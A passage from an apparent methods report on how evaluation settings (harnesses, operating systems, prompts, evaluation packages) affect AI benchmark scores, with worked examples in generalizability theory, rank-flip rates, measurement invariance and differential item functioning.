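Buchanan and colleagues used a different rule for Terminal-Bench 2.1. When a resource limit caused failures, they generally raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the marking program needed. The reference solution then fits within the limit, but an agent that has to explore may need much more, and many attempts still ran out of time.

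Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, ran the calibration. The team ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose reasonable settings that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the output limit.

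The limits work well for other models, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or output tokens. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The team had not turned on a setting that allows replies of up to 128,000 tokens, and turning it on might have helped. Sonnet's score may therefore still understate what it can do.

Evaluators can now tell from the version number which old results they can keep. If the first number changes, they must run the agents again, because the tasks or resources have changed. If the second changes, they only need to score the saved work again, and a change to the third requires neither. Version 4.0 also removed 8 tasks and repaired 19, so a higher score on 4.0 than on 3.0 would not by itself show that a model had improved.

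### Operating systems and workspaces

The rest of the machine can influence an agent in less obvious ways. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) reports that, given the same requests on both systems, several of four models chose Microsoft's .NET on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. Microsoft also tested whether agents would choose its Azure cloud service unprompted, but the account on the test machine was called "azureuser". The agent saw that name in every file path and picked Azure, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the name had influenced it.

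Development tools also affect an agent's performance. Many programmers use a language server, a program that flags errors as they write code. An agent that receives these warnings can correct a mistake at once, while the same agent in a bare test container may not notice the mistake until the build fails.

Microsoft says that, in its experience, the operating system and the harness cause the widest variation, while Epoch AI considers the environment's influence moderate compared with the harness's. Neither gives figures to support its claim, and they are considering different tasks. When an agent is asked to "build a REST API", the operating system can influence which language it chooses, but when it is asked to fix a bug in an existing Python program, the language is already set.

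There is little clean evidence on how much the operating system changes scores. *OS-Bench* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on moving software features between Linux and Windows. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the most tasks when the target was Linux (24 of 91, against 22 for GPT-5.6 Sol), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved the most when it was Windows (10 of 49, against 8 for Opus). Two-task gaps could easily be luck, and the Windows runs also used different tasks and a different harness. A proper test would run the same tasks in the same harness on both systems. Until someone does this, evaluators should use the system their users have and give the workspace a neutral name.

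### A common harness or each developer's own product

An evaluator can run every model in one harness or each model in its developer's own product. The evidence is mixed on whether models perform best in their developers' products, though people often assume they do.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two products with METR's own general harnesses. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete about half the time. METR repeatedly resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's harness in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

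One possible reason is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR also notes that it didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might have suited Codex better.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in either of the other two harnesses Liu and Han tested, but the lead was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. On Yao and colleagues' general tasks, all three GPT-5.6 models scored higher in at least three other harnesses than in Codex, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest in Claude Code. An evaluator who wants a model's best score should therefore try both the developer's product and at least one general harness.

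The two approaches support different conclusions:

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Common harness | which model does better in that harness | whether the order holds in another harness |
| Each developer's product | which product does better | whether the model or the harness is responsible |

Suppose model A scores 60 and model B scores 57 in a common harness, but A scores 62 and B scores 66 in their own products. B gains 9 points from its product, while A gains only 2. Running each model in the other's product, where the software allows it, would show whether B's product is better for both models or just suits B.

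Some published comparisons mix the two approaches. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.6 reported Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores from Terminus-2 for all models except OpenAI's, which ran in Codex. This probably helped OpenAI, since GPT-5.4 did much better in Codex under the standard time limits. Readers could still mistake the result for a comparison in a common harness.

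Whichever approach evaluators choose, they should first check that the harness works on their machines. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* did this for another coding benchmark by reproducing OpenAI's published GPT-5.4 score in Codex. A match is good evidence that the set-up works for that model, but a different model may call its tools in a format that the harness can't read.

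## Measuring how much the settings matter

Running two models in a second harness can show that their order changes. To estimate how often it changes and how much doubt the choice of settings casts on one model's lead, an evaluator has to vary the settings on purpose.

### Designing the study

In a crossed design, every model runs under every combination of the chosen settings. Changing one setting at a time takes fewer runs but can miss effects that appear only in combination. Suppose a short prompt lowers a model's score by 1 point and low effort also lowers it by 1 point, but the two together lower it by 10. An evaluator who tested each change separately would expect the two together to lower it by only 2.

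A crossed study has five steps:

1. List the values that people plausibly use, with a reason for each, before seeing any scores. The defaults of common libraries and products are a good start.
2. Check that all versions of a prompt ask for the same thing. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, points out that a paraphrase that adds a marking criterion is a different instrument. Messing also keeps the answer format and level of reasoning the same across prompt versions, so "think step by step" belongs under a separate setting.
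3. Give every model the same items under every combination.
4. Run each combination at least twice. With one run, the evaluator can't tell an interaction from run error, and the design "cannot compute its own noise floor", in the words of *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026).
5. Name the main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which crosses web search with other conditions, corrects only its primary tests for multiple comparisons and keeps the exploratory ones apart.

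The number of benchmark runs grows quickly with each added setting. Four models, three prompts, two effort levels and two harnesses make 48 combinations, or 96 runs if each combination is run twice. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can run every model on the same random sample of setting combinations.

### Splitting the variance by source

Generalizability theory is a method for estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* (2001) develops it further. To compare models across settings, the evaluator first specifies the models to be told apart and the range of settings the conclusion should extend to. The evaluator then estimates the variances in one study and uses them to predict how precise other study designs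 would be.

The method gives a variance for each term in the additive model of scores. Suppose the variances, in squared points, are 16 for models, 4 for settings, 6 for the model-by-setting interaction and 8 for run error. The square roots of the first two are 4 and 2, so a typical model scores 4 points above or below the average, and a typical setting shifts every model's score by 2 points.

To see how an evaluator would find these numbers, suppose that four models run twice under each of five settings. For each source, the evaluator calculates a mean square, a measure of variation that would equal the run error if nothing else affected the scores. On average, the mean squares would be:

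| Source | Mean square | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Run error | 8 | 8 |
| Interaction | 8 + 2 × 6 = 20 | (20 − 8) / 2 = 6 |
| Settings | 20 + 8 × 4 = 52 | (52 − 20) / 8 = 4 |
| Models | 20 + 10 × 16 = 180 | (180 − 20) / 10 = 16 |

Each multiplier is the number of runs that share an effect: two for each pairing of model and setting, eight for each setting and ten for each model. The evaluator observes only the mean squares and calculates the variances in the last column from them.

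Estimates from a few models or settings are rough. In Kishore's tutorial, which uses simulated data, three models gave a variance estimate of 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Adding prompts takes little effort, and Kishore suggests using six to ten checked wordings.

### Three ways to spend five runs

Now suppose the evaluator can afford five runs of each model and wants to know which of two models is better across settings in general. With five runs at one shared setting, the setting effect cancels, which leaves the interaction and the average run error. Repeating the run doesn't reduce the interaction. Only the run error shrinks, from a variance of 8 to 8/5. Because two models contribute, the variance of the difference is

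$$2\left(6 + \frac{8}{5}\right) = 15.2$$

and the standard error is its square root, 3.9 points.

If the evaluator runs both models once at each of the same five settings, the setting effect cancels and the interaction between model and setting averages out. The setting effect does not cancel if the evaluator runs one model five times at one setting and the other five times at a different setting.

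| Design | Variance of the difference | Standard error | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs at one shared setting | 2(6 + 8/5) = 15.2 | 3.9 | 19% |
| One run at each of five shared settings | 2(6/5 + 8/5) = 5.6 | 2.4 | 13% |
| Five runs at a different setting for each model | 2(4 + 6 + 8/5) = 23.2 | 4.8 | 22% |

The last column applies to two models picked at random, if all the effects follow normal distributions.

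More runs at the same setting can't reduce the first design's standard error below √12, or about 3.5 points, because they don't sample other settings. An evaluator who looked only at the variation between the five runs would calculate a standard error of √(2 × 8/5), or about 1.8 points. This is correct for the one setting tested, but it is less than half the standard error for settings in general.

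All three results assume that the settings are drawn at random, with equal weight, from the range that matters, and that the items stay fixed. They also assume that the two models react to settings independently. Two versions of one model may react alike, and then part of the interaction cancels. If their reactions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the first design falls from 3.9 to 3.0.

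If a company will only ever use one prompt and one harness, the interaction is part of what it wants to measure rather than error, and five runs at that setting are the best design. If someone needs to know whether a single model's score passes a threshold across settings, the setting effect stays in the error because there is no second model's score to subtract. The standard error is then √(4 + 6 + 8/5) = 3.4 points with five runs at one setting, and √((4 + 6 + 8)/5) = 1.9 points with one run at each of five settings.

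### Other questions and other prompts

The example keeps the questions fixed, so it measures benchmark accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, AI 800-3) distinguishes this from generalized accuracy, which covers all the similar questions the benchmark might have included. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error, so two models can differ reliably on one benchmark's questions without differing reliably on questions of that kind.

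Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. A mixed model treats some effects, such as the difficulty of each question, as draws from a population. The generalized form suits answers that are either right or wrong because it models the odds of a correct answer instead of the score itself. Across 22 language models and three benchmarks, the method gave narrower intervals than simple averaging but required more assumptions about the data.

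The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were consistent on each question but found some questions much harder than others. On logical fallacies, the questions differed less in difficulty, but answers to the same question varied more. Neither component measures the effect of a prompt or harness. To measure that, an evaluator has to vary the settings and add terms for them to the statistical model.

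Messing estimates how far an average score might move if the evaluator had drawn other questions and other reasonable prompts. On 200 questions from MMLU, questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score and prompts for 2.7%. Accuracy under the four prompts ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Most of the effort on such a test should go into adding questions.

Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent benchmark, by 17 models in six harnesses. He estimated that the model-by-harness interaction, meaning how much more a harness helps some models than others, has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When two models are compared in one harness, this interaction alone gives the difference between their scores a standard error of about 5 points (3.5 × √2), which adding tasks or runs doesn't reduce. The leaderboard's published uncertainty intervals separate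 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none remain separate once Messing allows for the tasks and the harness. The published intervals reflect only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, so they are enough to compare models on those tasks in that harness, but not to determine which model is the better agent.

Messing suggests running a pilot to find out where the variance lies before paying for a full study. The pilot would use at least 30 items, three prompts and five repeats, which takes about 450 requests for one model.

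### Ranking models or ranking products

The same leaderboard can be reliable for one claim and unreliable for another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies generalizability theory to 22 agent benchmarks and reports a generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in observed scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked. In the worked example, the coefficient is 16/(16 + 7.6) = 0.68 for five runs at one shared setting and 16/(16 + 2.8) = 0.85 for one run at each of five settings.

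On nine of the benchmarks, the coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking pairings of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the underlying models. The ranges come from the same data and differ because a harness that happens to suit one model counts as a real advantage when ranking pairings, but as error when ranking models.

With $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ harnesses, the coefficient for models is

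$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_{e}^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ the interaction of model and task, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the interaction of model and harness, and $\sigma_e^2$ everything left over. Adding tasks shrinks every error term except the one for harnesses. Hardy and colleagues calculate that infinitely many similar tasks would raise the coefficient by less than 0.1 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would go from 0.148 to 0.153.

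These benchmarks had only two or three harnesses each, so the estimates are imprecise. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between the rankings from two harnesses is 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.58. The analysis also treats one model at two effort levels as two models, so the coefficients don't measure how much effort levels change a ranking.

### Counting reversals in SafetyRepro

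Variances suit a study of many models, but a buyer choosing between two may prefer to know how often a change in settings reverses their ranking. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) counted these reversals among three open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) on five safety-related benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BBQ (social bias), CrowS-Pairs (social bias), ToxiGen (recognising implicit hate speech) and XSTest (refusing harmless requests).

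They varied four things:

- the prompt template: minimal, with a role, detailed, or step by step
- the sampling: always the top token, temperature 0.3, or temperature 0.7
- the number of solved examples in the prompt: 0, 3 or 5
- the scoring: by the label in the model's written reply, or by which of the listed answers the model gives the highest probability

Written replies allow 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. Scoring by probability involves no sampling, so it allows only 4 × 3 = 12. Four of the benchmarks work with both methods and have 36 + 12 = 48 combinations each, while CrowS-Pairs works only with probabilities and has 12. Three models give 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 scores. Each benchmark had a fixed set of 292 or 295 items, and each score at a temperature above zero is an average of five runs.

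For a pair of models, let $N_+$ be the number of combinations under which the first scores higher, $N_-$ the number under which the second does, and $|C|$ the total. The rank-flip rate is

$$\frac{\min(N_+, N_-)}{|C|}$$

The rate for a pair of models is zero if the same model always wins, and reaches its maximum of 50% if each wins half the time. The table shows the highest rate among the three pairs and how many of the six possible rankings of the three models appeared.

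| Benchmark | All combinations | Written replies only | Probabilities only | Orders, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 0% | 5 |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% | 5 |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 36.1% | 16.7% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | not possible | 25.0% | 3 |

The first column combines scores from written replies with scores from the probabilities a model gives the listed options. These methods measure different things, because a model can write a wrong answer even though it gives the right one the highest probability. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, combining them raises the flip rate well above the rate for either method alone. The column for written replies is the fairer summary, and it still shows reversals in a quarter to a third of the combinations for the least stable pair.

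The appearance of all six orders on XSTest is weak evidence that the settings matter, because three equally good models, ordered at random under each combination, would almost certainly produce all six in 48 attempts. One of the orders also appeared only at temperature 0.7. The flip rate is more informative, but it counts a lead of one question the same as a lead of 50. An evaluator could improve it by counting only reversals larger than the run error.

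Some combinations of settings may also have been broken. All three models had the same lowest score, 50.5%, on both ToxiGen and XSTest, which suggests that under some settings they gave the same answer to nearly every item. Software faults can also distort scores. Li and colleagues reran the whole study after a code review found eight faults, the worst of which cut the question off the end of long prompts. One score changed by 51 points between the two versions.

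Li and colleagues tested small models from 2024, compressed to 4 bits to fit an ordinary graphics card, which further limits the conclusions. A check of four combinations on larger versions gave mixed results. On XSTest, the gap between the best and worst combination fell from 35 points for the small Qwen model to 7 for one with 32 billion parameters, and from 14 to 2 for Yi. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew for both families, but two of the four combinations used each scoring method, so the gap may reflect the scoring more than the prompt. The study is good evidence that reasonable choices can reverse the order of small models on these tests. The results don't show how large the effect is for current leading models, and strong reasoning models have been much less sensitive to prompt wording on short-answer questions.

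### One model in three evaluation packages

Evaluation packages can give different results even when their nominal settings match. Li and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B through three common packages, each with no solved examples, no random sampling and 300 items.

| | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% |
| BBQ | not included | 91.0% | 68.3% |

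The packages differ by nearly 22 points on TruthfulQA and nearly 23 on BBQ. With 300 items, chance would rarely produce a gap above 8 points.

The packages' scores probably differ mainly because they measure different things. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full answers. HELM joins each answer to the question before ranking the answers, while Inspect shows the answers as lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters. A model may be able to identify the true statement but be poor at linking it to the letter C, or it may assign a higher probability to a common false phrase than to an unusual true one.

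The packages also format the prompt differently and may have drawn different items, so the study can't show how much each difference contributed. It covers only one model, so it also doesn't show whether changing packages would reverse a ranking. But it does show that two scores labelled "TruthfulQA, no examples, temperature 0" may not be comparable. Anyone comparing models should run them all in the same package and version.

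### Does the choice of settings decide the answer?

A critic could object that an evaluator can get almost any result by choosing which settings to test. A ranking will look stable if the evaluator tests ten nearly identical prompts, and arbitrary if the test includes a few bad ones.

Messing's MMLU data support the objection. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many of the replies. Messing excluded this prompt because all prompts had to ask for the same answer format. Keeping it and marking the unfinished replies wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

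Li and colleagues fixed the setting values and the rules for combining them before the analysis, to limit their own room for choice. They also marked the step-by-step template and temperature 0.7 as less typical of these benchmarks. Dropping both narrowed the range of settings but didn't always make models look more stable. The highest flip rate fell from 47.9% to 40.7% on TruthfulQA and from 25% to zero on CrowS-Pairs, but rose from 35.4% to 44.4% on ToxiGen.

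A flip rate or an interaction variance depends on which settings the evaluator tests. The best way to defend that choice is to take the settings from what people actually use, weight common ones more heavily, and exclude a setting only under a rule written in advance. If the evaluator also publishes the score for every combination, a reader who rejects some of the settings can leave them out and recalculate.

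The choice of range has less influence on which design is best. If the true interaction variance in the worked example is 12 instead of 6, the standard error for five runs at one shared setting rises from 3.9 to 5.2 points, while the standard error for one run at each of five shared settings rises only from 2.4 to 2.8. With no interaction, both designs give 1.8. For a conclusion about settings in general, spreading the runs over shared settings is therefore at least as precise as repeating one setting, whatever the size of the interaction.

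## Testing whether the benchmark measures the same thing under each setting

Flip rates and variances show how far scores move when the settings change, but not why. If a new answer format lowers a model's chemistry score by ten points, the model may have become worse at solving chemistry problems, or the score may now depend partly on how neatly the model writes its answers. In the second case, the drop is little evidence of a change in the model's chemistry ability.

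A test has measurement invariance if it relates to the underlying ability in the same way across groups or conditions. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement invariance, factor analysis and factorial invariance*, gave the standard definition, which is that test-takers of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. For a benchmark, the groups can be settings. Wu, Li and Zumbo, in *Measurement Invariance*, warn researchers never to assume comparability without evidence, even when the same people take a test at different times. Testing one model under two settings is a similar case.

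### The factor model and its three levels

A factor model treats the score on each item as a straight-line function of ability:

$$X_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i\theta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the score on item $i$ and $\theta$ is the ability. The intercept $\tau_i$ is the score expected at an ability of zero, the loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and $\varepsilon_i$ is error. Psychologists check three levels of invariance in order, each stricter than the last.

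| Level | What has to be equal across settings | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items reflect which ability | saying that the test has the same structure |
| Metric | the loadings as well | comparing how ability relates to other things, such as model size |
| Scalar | the intercepts as well | comparing average scores |

To see why averages need the scalar level, take one item marked out of 10 and two models whose abilities never change.

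| | Intercept | Loading | Model A (ability 6) | Model B (ability 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Setting 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Setting 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 |

Someone who compares A's score of 6 under setting 2 with B's score of 7 under setting 1 will pick the weaker model. Hirschfeld and von Brachel explain in *Multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis*, a guide to testing the levels, that unless ability and score have a stable relation, a difference in average scores may come from a difference in ability or from a change in that relation. Under setting 3, each unit of ability is worth fewer points, so A's lead shrinks from 2 points to 1, which can be mistaken for the setting hurting A more than B.

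When both models run under the same setting, a change of intercept cancels out, and a change of loading only widens or narrows the gap between their scores. If a test measures a single ability and its items work the same way for both models, no shared setting can reverse their order while their abilities stay fixed. A reversal too large to be chance therefore means the setting changed the two abilities by different amounts, the test measures more than one ability, or some items work differently for the two models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue against assuming invariance between models, because developers train them on different data. Extra training on legal texts could raise a model's average on MMLU, which has many law questions, without making it more capable in general.

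To test the levels, a researcher fits the factor model to the data from both settings, first with separate loadings and intercepts, then with equal loadings, then with equal intercepts too. A level fails if the added restriction makes the fit clearly worse. Many researchers judge this by the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit, and treat a change of more than 0.01 as a failure, according to *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026). This threshold is a convention; Putnick and Bornstein found no universally accepted criteria when they summarized the guidelines, according to *Structural validation of a brief, multidimensional measure of psychological flexibility and inflexibility*.

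*Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* shows how a test can meet one requirement for comparing groups but fail a stricter one. It compares Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples on several questionnaires. Requiring equal loadings changed the comparative fit index (CFI) by at most 0.007, but requiring equal intercepts lowered it by 0.023 to 0.061. The researchers could therefore compare correlations across the two groups, but they advised caution about comparing averages.

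### Items marked right or wrong

A straight line suits right-or-wrong items badly, because it eventually predicts a chance of success above 100%. Item response theory (IRT) replaces the line with an S-shaped curve, the kind that ETS used to link PISA's paper and computer scores:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

The difficulty $b_i$ is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of getting the item right. The discrimination $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. It corresponds to the loading, and $-a_ib_i$ corresponds to the intercept. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993) treats the two models as alternative ways to examine invariance.

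An item is invariant if $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the same under every setting. Otherwise, it shows differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that test-takers of equal ability have different chances of getting it right. If an item has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of getting it right. If a new setting raises the difficulty to 1, that chance falls to 50%. This is uniform DIF, because the item becomes harder at every level of ability. If the discrimination changes instead, weak models may do better on the item under one setting and strong models under the other.

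Multiple-choice items often need a third value, the chance that even a very weak model picks the right option. A setting that replaces the options with a free-text answer can change that value too.

### Has the ability changed, or only the items?

More reasoning can let a model solve problems that it couldn't solve before. Its score rises because the model is more able under that setting, and invariance is preserved because the items still measure ability in the same way. A format instruction violates invariance if it leads the model to write "$18" where the scoring program accepts only "18", because the items about money become harder to get right even though the model's arithmetic is as good as before.

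When scores differ between settings because the model's ability changed, both are correct for their own settings, and the evaluator only has to report which setting produced which score. If they differ because the items changed, the lower score misrepresents the model until someone fixes the fault.

Statistics can only partly separate a change in the models' ability from a change in the items' difficulty. Adding 0.5 to every model's ability has the same effect on the IRT formula as subtracting 0.5 from every item's difficulty. A DIF test can therefore find items that shift more or less than the others, but not a fault that affects all of them equally. When Karmakar and Chatterjee's program misread most of the step-by-step answers on ARC-Challenge, the way to discover the error was to search the replies.

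The opposite error is to flag items that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose that half of a benchmark's items need long reasoning and half need only recall, and that high effort quadruples the odds of success on the first half without affecting the second. A test that matches models on their total scores judges each item against the average improvement. By that standard, the odds of success seem to have about doubled on the reasoning items and halved on the recall items, so the test flags nearly every item. This happens because the benchmark measures two abilities and the setting improved only one of them.

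*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) may describe such a case. The study compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. Among models with the same overall refusal ability, results still differed by developer on 13 of 398 items. When the researchers matched models separately on their ability to refuse direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, only one item still showed a difference. The single score had apparently combined several tendencies. But the narrower ability scores are estimated from the same items being tested, so matching on them can also hide real differences between the developers.

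### A worked test on one item

The Mantel-Haenszel test is a simple way to check an item for uniform DIF. Suppose an evaluator runs a benchmark on 100 models under setting 1 and on 100 others under setting 2. The evaluator splits all 200 models into a lower-scoring and a higher-scoring group by total score, then looks at one item.

| Group | Right, setting 1 | Right, setting 2 | Odds, setting 1 | Odds, setting 2 | Odds ratio |
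|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 30/20 = 1.5 | 20/30 = 0.67 | 2.25 |
| Higher-scoring | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 45/5 = 9 | 40/10 = 4 | 2.25 |

The test combines the groups into a common odds ratio. In each group, the evaluator multiplies the right answers under setting 1 by the wrong answers under setting 2, and divides by the group's size. The sum of these goes on top. The bottom is the same with right and wrong exchanged:

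$$\frac{\dfrac{30\times30}{100}+\dfrac{45\times10}{100}}{\dfrac{20\times20}{100}+\dfrac{5\times40}{100}} = \frac{13.5}{6} = 2.25$$

Among models with similar total scores, the odds of getting this item right are 2.25 times as high under setting 1. ETS, the testing organisation, converts the ratio into an index:

$$\Delta = -2.35\,\ln(2.25) \approx -1.9$$

The minus sign means the item favours setting 1. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, give the usual cut-offs for the index's absolute value: below 1 is negligible, 1 to 1.5 is moderate, and 1.5 or more is large. By their formula for the significance test, the item has a chi-square of 5.1 and a p-value of about 0.02, so it counts as large. But ETS's full rule also requires a large index to be significantly greater than 1 in absolute value. This index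 has a standard error of about 0.8, so ETS would class the item as moderate.

A p-value of 0.02 is also weak evidence when the evaluator tests every item. On GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, a 5% threshold would flag about ten items even if none had DIF. To guard against this, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 sets of responses without DIF. They flagged only items that exceeded a cut-off based on the largest value in each simulated set.

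Two score groups are enough to show the arithmetic but too coarse for real use. Within the lower group, the setting 1 models might be more capable than the setting 2 models, and that difference would look like DIF. Large testing programmes avoid this by making a separate group for each total score, but that requires far more test-takers than an evaluator of AI models usually has.

### Repairing, keeping or removing a flagged item

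A flagged item behaves differently but isn't necessarily faulty. According to Cichrová and colleagues, DIF means that the item also depends on a second trait, and what to do about it depends on whether the test should measure that trait. If high effort helps on an item because it needs a long calculation, and the test should cover long calculations, the item should stay. If the second trait is the habit of writing a dollar sign, the evaluator should fix the scoring and rescore every model's replies. If a terse prompt makes a question ambiguous, the evaluator can reword the question and run it again.

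Experiments can often identify the second trait. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can change one detail of an item, such as the order of the options, and give it to the same model again. A researcher who suspects that the dollar sign is causing the gap can ask for the answer in cents and see whether the gap disappears.

Deleting flagged items is quicker, but it can change what the test covers. Suppose 20 of 100 science questions are about organic chemistry, and 8 of those have long formulas as answers, which the program misreads under one setting. Deleting those 8 leaves 12 organic chemistry questions out of 92, which lowers their share from 20% to 13%. The remaining organic chemistry questions have short answers and may be easier.

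Deleting items with DIF can also change which of two closely scored models ranks higher. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured DIF between five families of open models, such as Qwen and Llama, on five benchmarks. They kept the half of the items with the least DIF and weighted them to preserve the mix of subjects and difficulty. The overall rankings hardly changed, but on four of the benchmarks, 31–47% of the model pairs originally within one point of each other changed order. When the researchers kept the same number of items at random, typically 11–25% of those pairs did. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, about a third of the close pairs changed order under both methods.

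Zheng and Yang warn that their selections of low-DIF items are not better tests and do not justify removing items. They compared model families rather than settings, but the same caution applies. An evaluator who removes items should follow a rule written in advance, as when leaving out settings, and publish the scores with and without those items.

### Why these tests are harder with models

Even with the 200 models in the worked example, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.2 to 4.3. With 20 models, it would run from about 0.3 to 18. Factor analysis and IRT also need large samples, and their estimates depend on which models are in the sample, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out.

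The most useful remedy is the single-group design, in which the same models run under both settings. The comparison for each item then uses only the models that get it right under one setting and wrong under the other. Suppose that 27 models get an item right only under setting 1 and 9 only under setting 2, a ratio of 3. Suppose also that the ratio is 1.5 on a set of anchor items, which are items the evaluator has good reason to think the settings don't affect individually. In the simplest IRT model, all items discriminate equally and the setting changes every model's ability by the same amount. Under those assumptions, the 1.5 is the effect on ability, and dividing 3 by 1.5 gives the item's own shift, an odds ratio of 2.

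Related models cause a second problem, as they do when an evaluator converts scores between settings. If 100 models come from ten families of ten, and reactions to a setting correlate at 0.3 within each family, they provide about as much information on the average reaction as 27 unrelated models. Calculations that assume independence will flag too many items. A good check is to identify items to flag using some families and test those items on the others. Zheng and Yang did something similar. They split the models by uploader, chose items using one half and scored the other half.

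Repeated runs can't make up for a shortage of models. They give a better estimate of how often each model gets an item right, but thirty runs each of 25 models still amount to 25 test-takers, not 750. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) weighted its thirty runs per model so that each model counted once. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses mixed-effects models for the same purpose.

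The setting can also distort the scores used for matching. Suppose setting 2 makes the program misread every answer to 30 of 100 items. A model that can solve 70% of the items scores 70 under setting 1 and 49 under setting 2. Matching by total score pairs it with a model that scored 49 under setting 1 and can solve only 49% of the items. The other 70 items then look easier under setting 2, although they have not changed.

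Educational testers often deal with this by removing the flagged items from the matching score and testing again, which works if most items are sound. Evaluators of AI models can do better by running every model under a third, well-checked setting and matching on that score, which neither of the two settings under study can affect. If one of those two settings changes ability, the shift will appear in every item, so the evaluator still has to compare each item with the anchors.

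### What researchers have tested so far

No one appears to have published an invariance or DIF test of a capability benchmark across system prompts, effort levels or access paths. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) calls for tests of invariance across deployment settings, but it proposes a framework and doesn't run the tests.

The closest study, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), compares languages. It ran about 100 open models on translated versions of two benchmarks, MGSM (school mathematics) and Global MMLU (general knowledge). It used the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors, and tested the rest for differential item functioning (DIF) against English.

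| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with DIF, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |

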